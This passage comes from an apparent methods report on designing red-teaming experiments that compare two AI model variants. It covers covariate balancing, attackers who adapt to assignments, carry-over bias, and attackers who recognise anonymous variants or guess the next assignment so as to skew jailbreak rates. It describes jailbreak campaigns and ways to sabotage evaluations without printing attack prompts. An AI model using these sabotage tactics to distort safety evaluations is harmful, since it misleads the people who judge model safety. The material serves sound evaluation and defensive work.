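### Assigning a whole batch at once

Harshaw and colleagues' Gram–Schmidt walk does better because it uses all the features before it assigns any prompts. Every prompt starts at 0, halfway between B at −1 and A at +1. At each step, the method picks one undecided prompt as a pivot and calculates how to move the other undecided prompts with it so that the totals change as little as possible. It then makes this joint move forwards or backwards at random until at least one prompt reaches −1 or +1 and is settled. The probabilities of the two directions are set so that the average change is zero, which gives every prompt an even chance of going to either variant.

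Harshaw and colleagues find that this reduces imbalance by a factor of roughly the number of units divided by the number of covariates, compared with fully random assignment. For 1,000 prompts in 100 directions, that factor is ten. With φ = 0 the design would split each group of ten exactly five and five, whereas the balancing walk removes only a third of the variance. Assigning each prompt as it arrives therefore loses much of the possible variance reduction when there are many features. The theoretical error bound is also lower offline because it lacks the factor *c*.

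Few red-teaming campaigns can use this advantage. A team that already has all its single-message attacks can replay them on both variants instead of assigning each one to a single variant. The Gram–Schmidt walk would suit live conversations if the red-teamers write all the opening messages before any conversation starts. The openings can then supply the features, while the later messages still depend on one variant's replies.

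The original version balances only linear functions of the features. *Nonlinear Covariate Balance in Experimental Design*, a 2026 conference paper, extends it to squares, products and smoother curves. Listing every such combination would be slow, so the extended method uses a table of similarities between pairs of units. Approximating that table makes the method about as fast as the original. In the paper's simulations, the method improved accuracy when outcomes depended on nonlinear patterns. It also needs the whole batch in advance.

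*The Limits of Experimental Design* (Cytrynbaum, 2026) studies how quickly a design can approach the variance ceiling and proves that close matching is impractical with many features. With d features, halving the typical distance between partners requires 2<sup>d</sup> times as many units, which is about a thousand times as many for ten features. This holds for every pairing rule, even if the outcome is a linear function of the features.

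Cytrynbaum then proved a broader result for every design in which assignments depend only on the features and each unit has an even chance of getting either variant. If the team knows only that danger varies smoothly with the features, no such design is guaranteed to approach the ceiling unless the number of features is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of units. The natural logarithm of 6,280 units is 8.7, so a typical campaign can use only a few features if it needs that guarantee.

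A design can balance additive functions instead of every smooth function. In an additive function, each feature contributes its own curve and the contributions add up. Cytrynbaum shows that an additive version of the Gram–Schmidt walk can handle nearly as many features as units, up to a logarithmic factor. Adding a curve for each pair of features lowers the limit to roughly the square root of the number of units. Any variation in danger that these simpler functions don't capture remains in the error. The result suggests that a team assigning prompts live should give the balancing walk a few transformed features, such as a risk score and its square, rather than a whole embedding.

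### Simulation evidence

Simulations support these conclusions, though many use outcomes that are far easier to predict than jailbreaks. Morrison generated two or three features for each unit and compared five designs with between 100 and 100,000 units. In large samples, the shrinking radius beat Kapelner and Krieger's rule and came close to an ideal offline design that used the true function *g* and had all the units available at once. Morrison gave the outcomes very little random noise, with a variance of 0.01, to make differences between the designs easier to see. The simulations therefore show which designs perform better, but not how much a red team would gain.

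Arbour and colleagues' simulations have a similar limitation. Most used 1,000 subjects, with two or four features and random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. They compared the balancing walk with coin flips, equal random groups, biased coins and QuickBlock, an offline method that sorts similar subjects into small blocks. The walk had a lower error than QuickBlock, even in small samples, when outcomes were linear or nearly linear in the features, but QuickBlock did best when outcomes were strongly nonlinear.

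The walk also performed well in simulations where the features drifted or rose and fell over time. This matters for red teaming because techniques gain and lose popularity. However, the drift in those simulations did not depend on earlier assignments.

Cytrynbaum's main simulations are more realistic, starting from 12 published economics experiments with 96 to 1,200 units and 7 to 51 covariates. Cytrynbaum fitted models to each experiment's data and used them to generate new outcomes with realistic amounts of noise. The additive version of the Gram–Schmidt walk and the version with pairs of features both had lower variance than matched pairs in all 12. The version that tried to balance every smooth function did about as well as matched pairs on average. The additive version did best in every experiment, although in theory its variance has the highest floor of the three.

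In a separate simulation with 240 units, Cytrynbaum found that adding features kept lowering the lowest achievable variance but eventually raised the variance under matched pairs, because the new features made it harder to match on the important ones. In the same simulation, the original Gram–Schmidt walk gave almost no gain when the outcome was nonlinear in a way that linear balance missed.

All these designs are offline, and none of the simulations involves prompts. For live red teaming, they are evidence about which features to balance, but not about how large the gain would be.

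### A three- to four-fold gain in advertising data

The most striking result for an online rule comes from Morrison's simulations with advertising data. Criteo, an advertising company, had randomly shown or not shown adverts to users and recorded whether they visited the advertised site. Morrison used data from 10,000 users to fit models of the chance of a visit, then used the models to generate outcomes for other users. Morrison's design matched users on the first three principal components of their 12 features. Across 2,500 simulations, Morrison's reservoir design and Kapelner and Krieger's both had between a quarter and a third of the variance of coin flips, and in large samples Morrison's was 10–20% better than the other.

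At first sight, this suggests that a red team could manage with a third or a quarter of its prompts. Morrison's Proposition 1, the variance formula used above to derive the ceiling, shows what such a gain requires. Suppose that adverts have little effect, so that a user with features *X* visits with probability *p*(*X*) in either group. Write *p̄* for the average of *p*(*X*) and *q* for the average of its square. Under coin flips the formula gives a variance of 4*p̄*/*T*, and under perfect matching it gives 4(*p̄* − *q*)/*T*. The gain is therefore

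$$\frac{\bar p}{\bar p-q} = \frac{1}{1-q/\bar p}$$

The ratio *q*/*p̄* is the average predicted probability of a visit among the users who did visit. A three- to four-fold gain requires this ratio to be between 67% and 75%.

Part of such a gain may have nothing to do with features. Morrison used the inverse-probability estimate, which suffers when coin flips produce groups of unequal size. Equal groups alone would reduce its variance by a factor of 1/(1 − *p̄*), and matching on features has to supply the rest. The two factors multiply, so for a total gain of 3.5 they would be:

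| Share of users who visit | Factor from equal group sizes | Factor from matching on features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.05 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 71% | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Morrison's comparison included coin flips but no design that only equalized group sizes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from equal group sizes and how much from balancing the features. If half of the users visited, equal group sizes would account for more than half of the improvement on a multiplicative scale, but if only 5% visited, almost all of it would have to come from features that predicted visits extremely well.

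Neither explanation applies to jailbreak rates of a few per cent. In the running example, the inverse-probability estimate has a variance of 0.164/*T* under coin flips. Equal groups reduce it to 0.157/*T*, and perfect balance on prompt strength reduces it to 0.139/*T*. The total gain is a factor of 1.18, the product of 1.04 from equal group sizes and 1.13 from balancing prompt strength. A team that already planned to compare observed rates would gain only the factor of 1.13 from balancing prompt strength.

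Even compared with coin-flip assignment and the inverse-probability estimate, balancing cannot remove a larger share of the variance than the jailbreak rate of the most dangerous group of prompts the team can recognise in advance. Cutting the variance to a third would require such a group to succeed at least two-thirds of the time.

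## How well balance holds when attackers adapt

When an attacker reads a refusal and tries something else, the next prompt depends on the last assignment, because the other variant might have complied. The calculations so far assume that this never happens. When it does, the imbalance can grow even under a rule designed to limit it. Adaptive attackers can also bias the estimate, which is a separate problem.

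Research on online balancing uses three models of how prompts arrive, which Arbour and colleagues list in order of hostility. Under random arrivals, prompts are independent draws from one fixed population. An oblivious attacker may choose any sequence, even the worst one for the assignment rule, but without knowing how the coin flips fall. An adaptive attacker sees every earlier assignment before choosing the next prompt.

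Arbour and colleagues prove their guarantees for oblivious attackers only. Their Assumption 2 is

$$w_{t-1} \perp x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$$

where *w*<sub>t−1</sub> is the imbalance after *t* − 1 prompts and *x*<sub>t</sub> is the next prompt's list of covariates. Once the covariates of the earlier prompts are known, the current imbalance must carry no further information about the next one. Attackers may follow fashions or copy one another's prompts, but they may not react to which variant received them.

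### A prompt at right angles to the imbalance

Suppose every prompt's list *x* has length 1. Sending the prompt to A changes the imbalance *w* to *w* + *x*, and sending it to B changes it to *w* − *x*. The squared length of the new imbalance is

$$\lVert w \pm x\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 \pm 2\,w\cdot x + \lVert x\rVert^2$$

Assigning a prompt to one variant adds its vector *x*, of length 1, to the imbalance *w*, and assigning it to the other subtracts *x*. The squared length of the imbalance therefore changes by 1 + 2*w*·*x* or 1 − 2*w*·*x*. A balancing rule chooses the assignment that makes the *w*·*x* term negative, or makes that assignment more likely. But if the attacker picks a prompt at right angles to the imbalance, *w*·*x* is zero and both assignments lengthen the imbalance equally. If the attacker does this at every step, the squared length grows by 1 each time whatever the rule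 does, so an imbalance that starts at zero has length √*T* after *T* prompts.

Here are four steps with two covariates, such as two scores measured from their averages:

| Prompt | Covariates | Sent to | New imbalance | Squared length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | B | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | A | (1.71, −0.29) | 3 |
| 4 | (0.17, 0.99) | B | (1.54, −1.28) | 4 |

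If the fourth prompt had gone to A, the imbalance would have been (1.88, 0.69), which also has a squared length of 4.

Under coin flips the middle term averages zero, so the expected squared length after *T* prompts is also *T*. The attacker has therefore cancelled the whole benefit of balancing. The balancing walk is in fact reduced to coin flips, because it assigns any prompt with *w*·*x* = 0 by a fair coin flip. After 1,000 prompts the imbalance has length of about 32. Bansal and Nikolov (2026) point out in *Discrepancy Theory* that at least one of the two covariates must then be out of balance by at least √(*T*/2), or about 22.

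The attacker cannot do much more damage than that. Guillen and Kobzar (2026) show in *Online Komlós Converges to Mean Curvature Flow* that the best rule keeps the imbalance in every covariate at or below √*T* against an attacker who sends one prompt at a time, however many covariates there are. The balancing walk also limits the damage. As long as its probability formula applies, the middle term averages −2(*w*·*x*)²/*c*, which is never positive, so the expected squared length cannot exceed its value under coin flips.

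A rule that could revise some earlier assignments would keep better balance. *Online Discrepancy with Recourse for Vectors and Graphs* (2021) shows that such a rule can keep the imbalance small even against adaptive attackers. A red team can't revise an earlier assignment, because the variant has already answered the prompt.

The attack needs at least two covariates. With only one, the imbalance and the prompt are both single numbers, and the only number orthogonal to a nonzero imbalance is zero. A rule that always reduces the imbalance then keeps it at 1 or below. But group size counts as a covariate, so a team that balances group sizes and one continuous score is still vulnerable to the attack.

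### Categories restrict the attacker

When prompts are sorted into categories, an attacker has fewer choices and can't fine-tune the prompts. If each prompt belongs to one category, alternating between the variants within each category keeps every imbalance at one or below, as Wengiel (2026) notes in *Online Discrepancy of Sparse Random Vectors over Long Horizons*. Blocks of two within cells do the same, whatever the attacker knows. The drawback is the number of cells, since *n* yes-or-no covariates produce 2<sup>n</sup> possible profiles. *On-Line Balancing of Random Inputs* (2019) reports that no rule can guarantee a limit on imbalance that grows more slowly than exponentially in *n*.

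Small imbalances within cells can still add up. Suppose an attacker can see which variant answers and sends one prompt to each of the 200 cells formed by 20 techniques and ten harm categories. If the prompt goes to A, the attacker leaves that cell alone. If it goes to B, the attacker sends a second prompt, which must go to A, and then repeats the process in that cell. Each cell takes three prompts on average, so after about 600 prompts every cell has one more prompt on A than on B, and A has 200 more in total. Coin flips would typically leave a difference of 24 over the same number of prompts.

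Minimization avoids this if the rule also tracks the overall total. Wengiel gives a limit for a greedy rule that is the same as minimization without a coin. If each prompt counts towards exactly two of *n* totals, no imbalance after *T* prompts exceeds the smaller of 2*n* and 4(2*T*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Tracking the 200 cells and the overall total would therefore keep the difference in group size to at most 42 after 600 prompts.

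For ten harm categories and 20 techniques balanced separately, the limit on imbalance is 60 however long the campaign lasts. Coin flips typically produce an imbalance of 56 in a category containing half of 6,280 prompts, so the limit is no better than their usual result there. Adding five languages as a third covariate raises the limit that Wengiel's formula guarantees to 1,122, which is useless in a campaign of a few thousand prompts. A lower limit may be possible when each prompt takes exactly one value of each covariate.

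### Guarantees against oblivious attackers

An attacker who must choose the prompts in advance can do far less damage if the assignment rule uses randomness. If the rule is deterministic, anyone who knows it can work out every assignment beforehand and prepare the same right-angled sequence.

Alweiss, Liu and Sawhney (2020) proved in *Discrepancy Minimization via a Self-Balancing Walk* that a randomized rule, the self-balancing walk, keeps the imbalance in every covariate within a constant times log(*nT*/δ) throughout, with probability 1 − δ. Arbour and colleagues adapted this walk for experiments. The proof holds the next prompt fixed and tracks the distribution of the imbalance over all possible outcomes of the earlier coin flips. That step fails when the attacker chooses the prompt after seeing the flips.

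*Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization* (Kulkarni, Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) lowered the limit to a constant times √(log *T*) and proved that no rule can improve on this order, even with two covariates. Its algorithm is impractical because the running time grows exponentially with the number of prompts. *Optimal Online Discrepancy Minimization in Linear Time* (Aden-Ali, 2026) reached the same order with a fast algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro discovered both the algorithm and the main proof.

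The new algorithm runs three random walks. For each new prompt, a walk can step forwards along the prompt's covariates, step backwards or stay put, with probabilities that keep its position normally distributed with variance 1. The algorithm coordinates the walks so that their three steps always add up to +1 or −1, and that sum decides which variant gets the prompt. The imbalance is the sum of the three positions, so its variance in any direction is at most 9, however many prompts arrive.

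The table compares limits on the largest imbalance in either of two covariates at any time during a campaign. Each limit holds with 95% probability. The limits for the walk come from Bansal and Nikolov's version of the proof.

| Prompts | √*T* | Balancing walk | Aden-Ali's algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 32 | 24 | 18 |
| 6,280 | 79 | 28 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 38 | 24 |

These are worst cases, and typical imbalances are much smaller. The variance limit is more informative when there are many covariates. With 1,000 prompts, a variance of 9 improves on coin flips for up to 111 equally common directions, while the walk's guarantee does so for up to about 47.

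### Attackers who cannot aim exactly

Even an attacker who knew the imbalance would struggle to write a prompt whose covariates were at exactly the right angle to it.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies attackers who have only partial control over each prompt. At each step, the attacker sees everything so far and chooses a probability distribution, from which the prompt is drawn at random. The distribution's density can't exceed 1/σ times the uniform density at any point. With σ = 0.01, the attacker can confine the prompt to any 1% of the space, but not to a smaller part.

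Their main tool is a comparison between the attacker's choices and random ones. If each step comes with 1,000 uniform draws and σ is 0.01, then over a campaign of 1,000 prompts there is a 96% chance that every prompt the attacker sends can be matched to one of the draws for that step. Events that are rare enough among the random draws must therefore also be rare in the attack. They use this to prove that the imbalance stays within a constant times log²(*Tn*/σ).

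The result depends on the demanding condition that the attacker's prompts vary equally in all directions at every step, so that some of them give the rule a chance to correct the imbalance. Without this condition, Haghtalab and colleagues show that the imbalance can again reach the order of √(*T*/*n*), although their attacker chooses prompts very precisely, with a σ of one in 80 million for two covariates and 1,000 prompts. A red-teamer who settles on one technique also violates the condition, even without trying to cause imbalance. The limit is also loose. Even with a constant of 1, two covariates and σ = 0.01, it falls below √*T* only after about 75,000 prompts.

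For the balancing walk, a direct calculation is more useful. Suppose each prompt misses the right angle by θ degrees, so that *w*·*x* is the length of *w* times sin θ, give or take the sign. The expected squared length *V* then follows

$$V_t = \left(1-\frac{2\sin^2\theta}{c}\right)V_{t-1}+1$$

With 1,000 prompts and *c* = 21, as before, this gives:

| Attacker's aim | Squared imbalance after 1,000 prompts |
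| --- | --- |
| Exact | 1,000 |
| Misses by 5° | 710 |
| Misses by 15° | 160 |
| Misses by 30° | 42 |
| Random direction, two covariates | 21 |

The walk keeps most of its advantage over coin flips when an attacker's aim is off by 15°. With only two covariates, an attacker must aim to within a few degrees to spoil the balance.

With many covariates, ordinary prompts upset the balance almost as much as prompts chosen by a skilled attacker, because two random directions in 100 dimensions are typically within about 6° of a right angle. This is why the walk corrected so little of the imbalance with 100 covariates.

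### Which model fits red-teamers

Red-teamers adapt. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2025 paper on detecting jailbreaks, 48 students attacked an Italian language model in conversations that averaged 2.95 adversarial prompts. About two-thirds of those prompts therefore came after the model had answered at least one. If the team assigns each message separately, later messages can violate Assumption 2.

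Automated attackers adapt too. The agent in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) records how well its attacks have worked, and over a run it increasingly chose attacks that were effective and used few resources. Adapting doesn't always help, though. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an automated attacker that could learn from its failures over several turns, but across 100 prompts it succeeded less often than independent repetitions of its first step would have. It may still have changed its prompts after a refusal, which matters for balance even if the changes didn't make its attacks more successful.

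These attackers want a jailbreak. In the human red-teaming study by Nasr and colleagues, a successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and participants could earn nothing by unbalancing two groups. They learned whether each attempt had worked and revised their best prompt accordingly.

With the same 200 cells and blocks of two, an attacker who adapts this way might start each cell with a strong prompt from the running example, repeat the approach after a success and abandon it after a refusal. This attacker would send about 240 prompts in all. The two groups would typically differ by 14 prompts, compared with 16 under coin flips and 200 under deliberate sabotage.

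The difference is partly systematic. A complies more often, so a prompt sent to A is more likely to be followed by another, which goes to B. On average, B receives five more prompts than A. Attackers who only want to succeed can therefore remove most of the benefit of balancing, but here the groups are still at least as equal as coin flips would make them.

An attacker trying to sabotage the balance would need to know which variant answered each prompt, how the team encodes covariates and, in a shared campaign, what everyone else has sent. The team can withhold all of this. If each variant keeps the same alias throughout, though, an attacker can still tell the two apart and count the prompts each receives, even without knowing their real names. The replies may also reveal which variant wrote them.

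Most red-teaming therefore falls between the oblivious and adaptive models. The prompts depend on earlier assignments, but only through the replies, and nobody chooses them to increase the imbalance. None of the guarantees above covers exactly this case, so a team should check the balance in its own data.

### Checking the imbalance in the logs

To run the check, the team needs only each prompt's covariates in order of arrival, the assignments and the balancing rule's settings. The team calculates the imbalance in each important covariate after every prompt and plots it against two sets of simulations on the same sequence of prompts. One set assigns the prompts by coin flip, and the other reruns the balancing rule with fresh random numbers. A thousand runs per set are enough.

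If the attackers were oblivious, the real campaign is one more run of the rule, so its imbalance should be typical of the reruns. Suppose a technique appears in half of 1,000 prompts. Coin flips typically leave an imbalance of 22, while the balancing walk leaves 3 to 5. An imbalance of 15 in the real campaign would be unremarkable for coin flips but far outside the range of the reruns. It would mean that either the prompts depended on earlier assignments or the software did not apply the rule correctly.

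The shape of the curve also helps, because the imbalance levels off under a working rule but keeps growing roughly in proportion to √*t* under coin flips or against a successful saboteur. Brief peaks are normal. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (2025) shows that even random arrivals will, by chance, contain runs of prompts nearly at right angles to the imbalance. Wengiel proves for one model of random categories that the highest peak grows slowly with the length of the campaign, while the imbalance at any time fixed in advance does not. The team should give the final imbalance more weight than the peaks because it is the one that enters the estimate.

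A good result shows that the recorded covariates stayed balanced, but not that the attackers were oblivious. To test for adaptation directly, the team can compare how often authors repeat a technique after a prompt that went to A and after one that went to B. This test is weak when jailbreaks are rare. If authors repeat a technique only after a success, the two repeat rates in the running example differ by 1.4 percentage points, which is as hard to detect as the difference between the variants.

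## How adaptive attackers bias the comparison

An adaptive attacker can bias the comparison even when every recorded covariate is balanced. Sending more prompts shrinks the random error but leaves the bias the same size. The bias can arise in a campaign of only two prompts.

### Two prompts, three answers

An attacker sends two prompts with the same harm category and technique. The first breaks variant A 40% of the time and variant B 20% of the time. If the first prompt succeeds, the attacker builds on it, and the second breaks either variant 80% of the time. If the first fails, the second breaks either variant only 20% of the time. A coin flip assigns the first prompt, and a matching rule sends the second to the other variant, so each variant gets one prompt with identical covariates.

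If the first prompt went to A, the second succeeds with probability 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%. If it went to B, the figure is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. These chances do not depend on where the second prompt goes:

| Second prompt goes to | First went to A | First went to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 44% | 32% |
| B | 44% | 32% |

The difference on the first prompt is 20 percentage points under any of the designs below. The difference on the second prompt varies because the designs compare different cells of this table. The matching rule never sends both prompts to the same variant, so it compares A after B (32%) with B after A (44%). Coin flips fill all four cells equally. If each variant faced the attacker alone, only the cells for A after A and B after B would have data.

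| Design | Second prompt on A | Second prompt on B | Difference | Average over both prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching rule | 32% | 44% | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Coin flips | 38% | 38% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each variant alone | 44% | 32% | +0.12 | 0.16 |

The true average effect over the prompts actually sent is 0.10, because the variants differ by 0.20 on the first prompt and not at all on the second. Coin flips recover this figure on average, but the matched design gives 0.04 because of its assignment rule. The gap between 0.10 and 0.16 comes instead from carry-over, in which an attacker uses what it learned from one variant against the other. Coin flips do not remove this gap, because 0.10 and 0.16 are correct values of different quantities.

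### When the assignment and the attacker respond to the same history

The matched design biases the comparison because A's weakness helps the attacker write a better second prompt, which the rule then sends to B. A's failure therefore raises B's jailbreak rate.

Each prompt still has an even chance overall of going to either variant. Morrison notes that this is enough for an unbiased estimate when units arrive independently, but here the second prompt depends on the first assignment. Arbour and colleagues also assume that outcomes become available only when the experiment ends, whereas a red-teamer reads each reply before writing the next prompt.

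The error identity gives the size of the bias. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the assignment probability, the chance that prompt *t* goes to A given everything that has happened so far, and let *s*<sub>t</sub> be the expected sum of the prompt's two potential outcomes given the same history. The average error of the inverse-probability estimate is then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[(2p_t-1)\,s_t\bigr]$$

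The factor 2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1 measures how far the rule tilts the coin. It is 0 for a fair coin, +1 if the prompt must go to A and −1 if it must go to B. If the coin is always fair, every term is zero, whatever the attacker does. In the example, if the first prompt went to A, the second has a tilt of −1 and a sum of 0.88, and if the first went to B, the second has a tilt of +1 and a sum of 0.64. The product of tilt and sum averages −0.12, and dividing by the two prompts gives a bias of −0.06.

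A smaller tilt produces a smaller bias. *Mathematical programming tools for randomization purposes in small two-arm clinical trials*, a 2024 case study of minimization, normally gives the favoured group a probability of 0.8. If the second prompt went to the other variant with that probability, the average estimate would be 0.064. With Efron's 2/3, it would be 0.08. The balancing walk with *c* = 21 tilts the coin so little that the bias would be below 0.003.

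The bias is also much smaller when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose the attacker draws the first prompt from the mix in the running example, then sends a strong prompt after a success or another prompt from the mix after a failure. The matched design gives a difference of 1.38 percentage points, while the true effect over the prompts sent is 1.47 and the difference when each variant is tested alone is 1.57. The bias relative to the true effect over the prompts sent is 0.09 points, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.5 points in a campaign of 6,280 prompts. But attackers also learn from partial answers, which may be far more common than full jailbreaks, and they can build on what they learn over many prompts. Either could make the bias larger.

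A design can use past outcomes without causing this bias. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments that reassign many units, such as regions, every period. Before each period, the method draws random half-and-half splits until it finds one that balances the units' previous outcomes. Swapping the two groups would give an equally acceptable split, so each unit has a probability of exactly one half of being in either group, given everything that came before. Without carry-over, the estimate is therefore unbiased. This works because the method assigns all the units in a period together. A rule that assigns one prompt at a time can correct an imbalance only by making one variant more likely than the other.

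### Carry-over and the choice of target

So far, each prompt has had two potential outcomes, one for each variant. Two are not enough if a prompt's wording depends on which variant answered the previous prompt. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) studies experiments that switch a single unit, such as a city, between two treatments over time, and defines an outcome for every possible path of assignments. With two prompts there are four paths, which correspond to the four cells of the first table.

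Their target is the effect of always using one treatment rather than always using the other, as in a permanent deployment. In the two-prompt example, this effect is 0.16. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) instead considers the effect at each step given the assignments that actually came before. That effect averages 0.10 over the two prompts.

A team deciding which variant to release will usually want 0.16, because after release attackers will face only that variant and learn from its replies. The 0.10 figure suits a narrower question, such as which variant better withstands prompts from attackers who have learned from both. It also depends on how the campaign splits prompts between the variants. If attackers meet A more often, they may learn more and write different prompts, so the true effect can change with the split even when the attackers are the same.

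Coin-flip data can sometimes recover the deployment effect. If only the previous prompt matters, the team can compare second prompts that followed a first prompt to the same variant, which Zeng and colleagues call the "stay" groups. In the example, the rates are 44% on A and 32% on B, and averaging this 0.12 difference with the difference for first prompts gives 0.16. This method leaves half of the second prompts unused. Zeng and colleagues' design splits the units that last received each treatment into equal halves, so each stay group always contains a quarter of the units.

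The share of prompts unaffected by the other variant falls quickly as attackers remember more. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) assumes that carry-over lasts at most *m* periods, so an outcome depends only on the current assignment and the *m* before it. If each assignment is a coin flip, only one prompt in 2<sup>m</sup> has all of those assignments on one variant, which is one in 32 for *m* = 5 and one in 1,024 for *m* = 10.

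A short limit on how long effects carry over makes sense in some markets, such as Bojinov and colleagues' example of ride-hailing, where the effect of surge pricing typically fades after one or two hours. But a red-teamer who finds a working technique will probably keep using it for the rest of the campaign. In that case, the team can measure the deployment effect only by keeping each attacker on one variant.

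Balancing the order in which attackers meet the variants doesn't solve the problem either. Psychologists often give each participant both treatments and balance the order across participants, as the matching rule does with attackers. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) defines direct carry-over as the difference between a participant's outcome after both treatments and the outcome if only the second had been given. The carry-over effects would cancel if meeting A first raised the later success rate as much as meeting B first. In the example they don't cancel, because the attacker succeeds more often against A and so learns more from it. What attackers learn may also transfer unequally. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that broke the most robust model worked on many other models, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on it.

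### Guessing the next variant

Attackers can also bias the comparison by guessing the next assignment. Clinical trials have long faced the same problem. A doctor who expects the next patient to receive the new drug may admit a healthier patient, perhaps without meaning to. Bather (1995), in *Response Adaptive Allocation and Selection Bias*, credits Blackwell and Hodges (1957) with the standard measure of this risk, which is the largest number of assignments that an experimenter who knows the design can expect to guess correctly.

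If fair coin flips assign the prompts, no strategy can guess more than half the assignments correctly on average. If a team instead shuffles 500 As and 500 Bs into a random order, someone who sees the past assignments and always guesses the variant with fewer prompts so far will be right about 519 times in 1,000 on average. The least predictable way to get equal groups is to flip fair coins until one variant has its 500 prompts and send the rest to the other. This lowers the expected number of correct guesses to about 513. Requiring only the final totals to be equal therefore makes assignments slightly more predictable than coin flips do, while rules that keep the groups equal throughout make them much more predictable.

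Bather calculated how much such guesses can bias a trial. In one example, the two treatments are equally good, and with probability θ the rule gives the next patient whichever treatment is doing better so far. The experimenter prefers one treatment, and picks a patient with an expected response δ above average when the rule is more likely to assign that treatment and δ below average when it is less likely to. At worst, this has the same effect as a true difference of about 2δ(2θ − 1) between the treatments. With δ equal to a tenth of a standard deviation, the preferred treatment won 67% of 10,000 simulated trials at θ = 0.7 and 76% at θ = 0.9.

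The same calculation applies to red-teaming. Suppose A and B are equally robust, and a strong prompt breaks either one 20% of the time and an ordinary prompt 1% of the time. An attacker who believes A is weaker sends a strong prompt whenever the rule favours A and an ordinary one whenever it favours B. The team does not record prompt strength, so its rule cannot correct for this. If the attacker guesses a share *g* of the assignments correctly, A will appear weaker by (2*g* − 1) × 19 percentage points. The table applies this formula to the shares of correct guesses in Atkinson's simulations.

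| Rule | Correct guesses | False difference in jailbreak rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips | 50% | 0 points |
| Atkinson's rule | 56% | 2.3 points |
| Efron's coin within cells | 62% | 4.6 points |
| Minimization with a 2/3 coin | 64% | 5.3 points |
| Blocks of two within cells | 75% | 9.5 points |
| Minimization without a coin | 93% | 16.3 points |

These are worst cases, because the attacker knows all the running totals and has plenty of strong prompts. But most of the false differences are several times larger than the true difference of 1.4 points in the running example. An attacker can bias the comparison without intending to sabotage it, because anyone paid for successful jailbreaks has a reason to save the best prompts for the variant that seems weaker.

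A fair coin protects the comparison only if the team flips it after the attacker has submitted the prompt. If the platform displays the variant's alias first, the attacker doesn't have to guess, and in this example the false difference reaches the full 19 points even with coin flips.

### Recognising the variants

Guessing the next assignment requires knowing which variant answered the earlier prompts, and the replies may reveal this even if the team hides the names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested whether users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous replies, could tell which model had written a reply. For each prompt, a simple classifier learned from the words in 50 replies by the target model and 50 by others. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most of the 22 models more than 95% of the time. Harmful requests,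 which are what red-teamers send, were among the prompts that gave the highest accuracy.

Attackers can also ask a model who it is, but the answer usually reveals only the model's family. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this method to trace 64 unreleased models to 10 providers and left another 14 unidentified. Two variants of one model would probably give the same answer.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart from their words alone. Cho and Kim (2026) found in *InterPol* that simple text features became less reliable for pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while a language model they trained to recognise one target stayed more reliable. Two versions of one model may be even more alike. But two sets of safeguards may be easy to distinguish if one blocks requests with a stock message and the other lets the model write its own refusal.

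An attacker also needs examples to learn from, and the platform may be their only access to an unreleased variant. If the platform gives each variant a constant alias, every reply is a correctly labelled example.

### Defences and their costs

The team can hide the labels by dropping aliases and replacing every refusal with the same text. This makes the test less realistic, because real attackers usually know which system they face and learn from how it refuses, so the measured jailbreak rates may be too low for both variants. Hiding the labels also doesn't remove the bias in the two-prompt example, because that bias doesn't depend on the attacker knowing which variant answered.

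More randomness reduces both the guessing problem and the bias from adapting to earlier replies. Zhang (2019), in *Efficient Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Smallest Selection Bias in Clinical Trials*, writes the expected share of correct guesses as

$$\frac12+\frac1T\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left|p_t-\tfrac12\right|$$

This depends on the same tilt as the bias formula. Zhang proves that under Pocock and Simon's minimization, the share stays above one half no matter how long the trial runs. Blocks within cells and minimization without a coin have the same weakness.

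Zhang therefore proposes a rule whose corrections weaken as the trial grows. At the suggested setting, when a trial is 16 times as long, the share of correct guesses exceeds 50% by about half as much, and the typical imbalance about doubles, whereas under coin flips it would grow fourfold. The rule is a good compromise for very long campaigns, but a campaign of a few thousand prompts gains less because the predictability fades slowly.

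At current jailbreak rates, assigning prompts by a fair coin requires only slightly more prompts than balancing. In the running example, balancing reduces the number from 6,280 to 5,570 at best. A team that suspects its attackers can recognise the variants should use the fair coin, because the false differences in the table are larger than any difference that balancing would help it detect.

The team can also make the next assignment harder to predict by balancing on covariates that attackers cannot see, such as a risk score from a private model. But the team may then have to leave out useful covariates that attackers can work out for themselves, such as harm category and technique. Like hidden labels, private covariates do not prevent the bias in the two-prompt example.

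Bather suggests collecting patients in small groups before randomising them, which keeps some balance without biasing the coin. A red team could hold a prompt until a similar one arrives from another attacker, then flip a fair coin to decide which of the two goes to A. Both attackers have already written their prompts, so neither can react to the flip, and each prompt has an even chance of going to A given everything that came before. This removes the bias from history-dependent assignment and makes guessing the assignment useless, but it does not remove carry-over.

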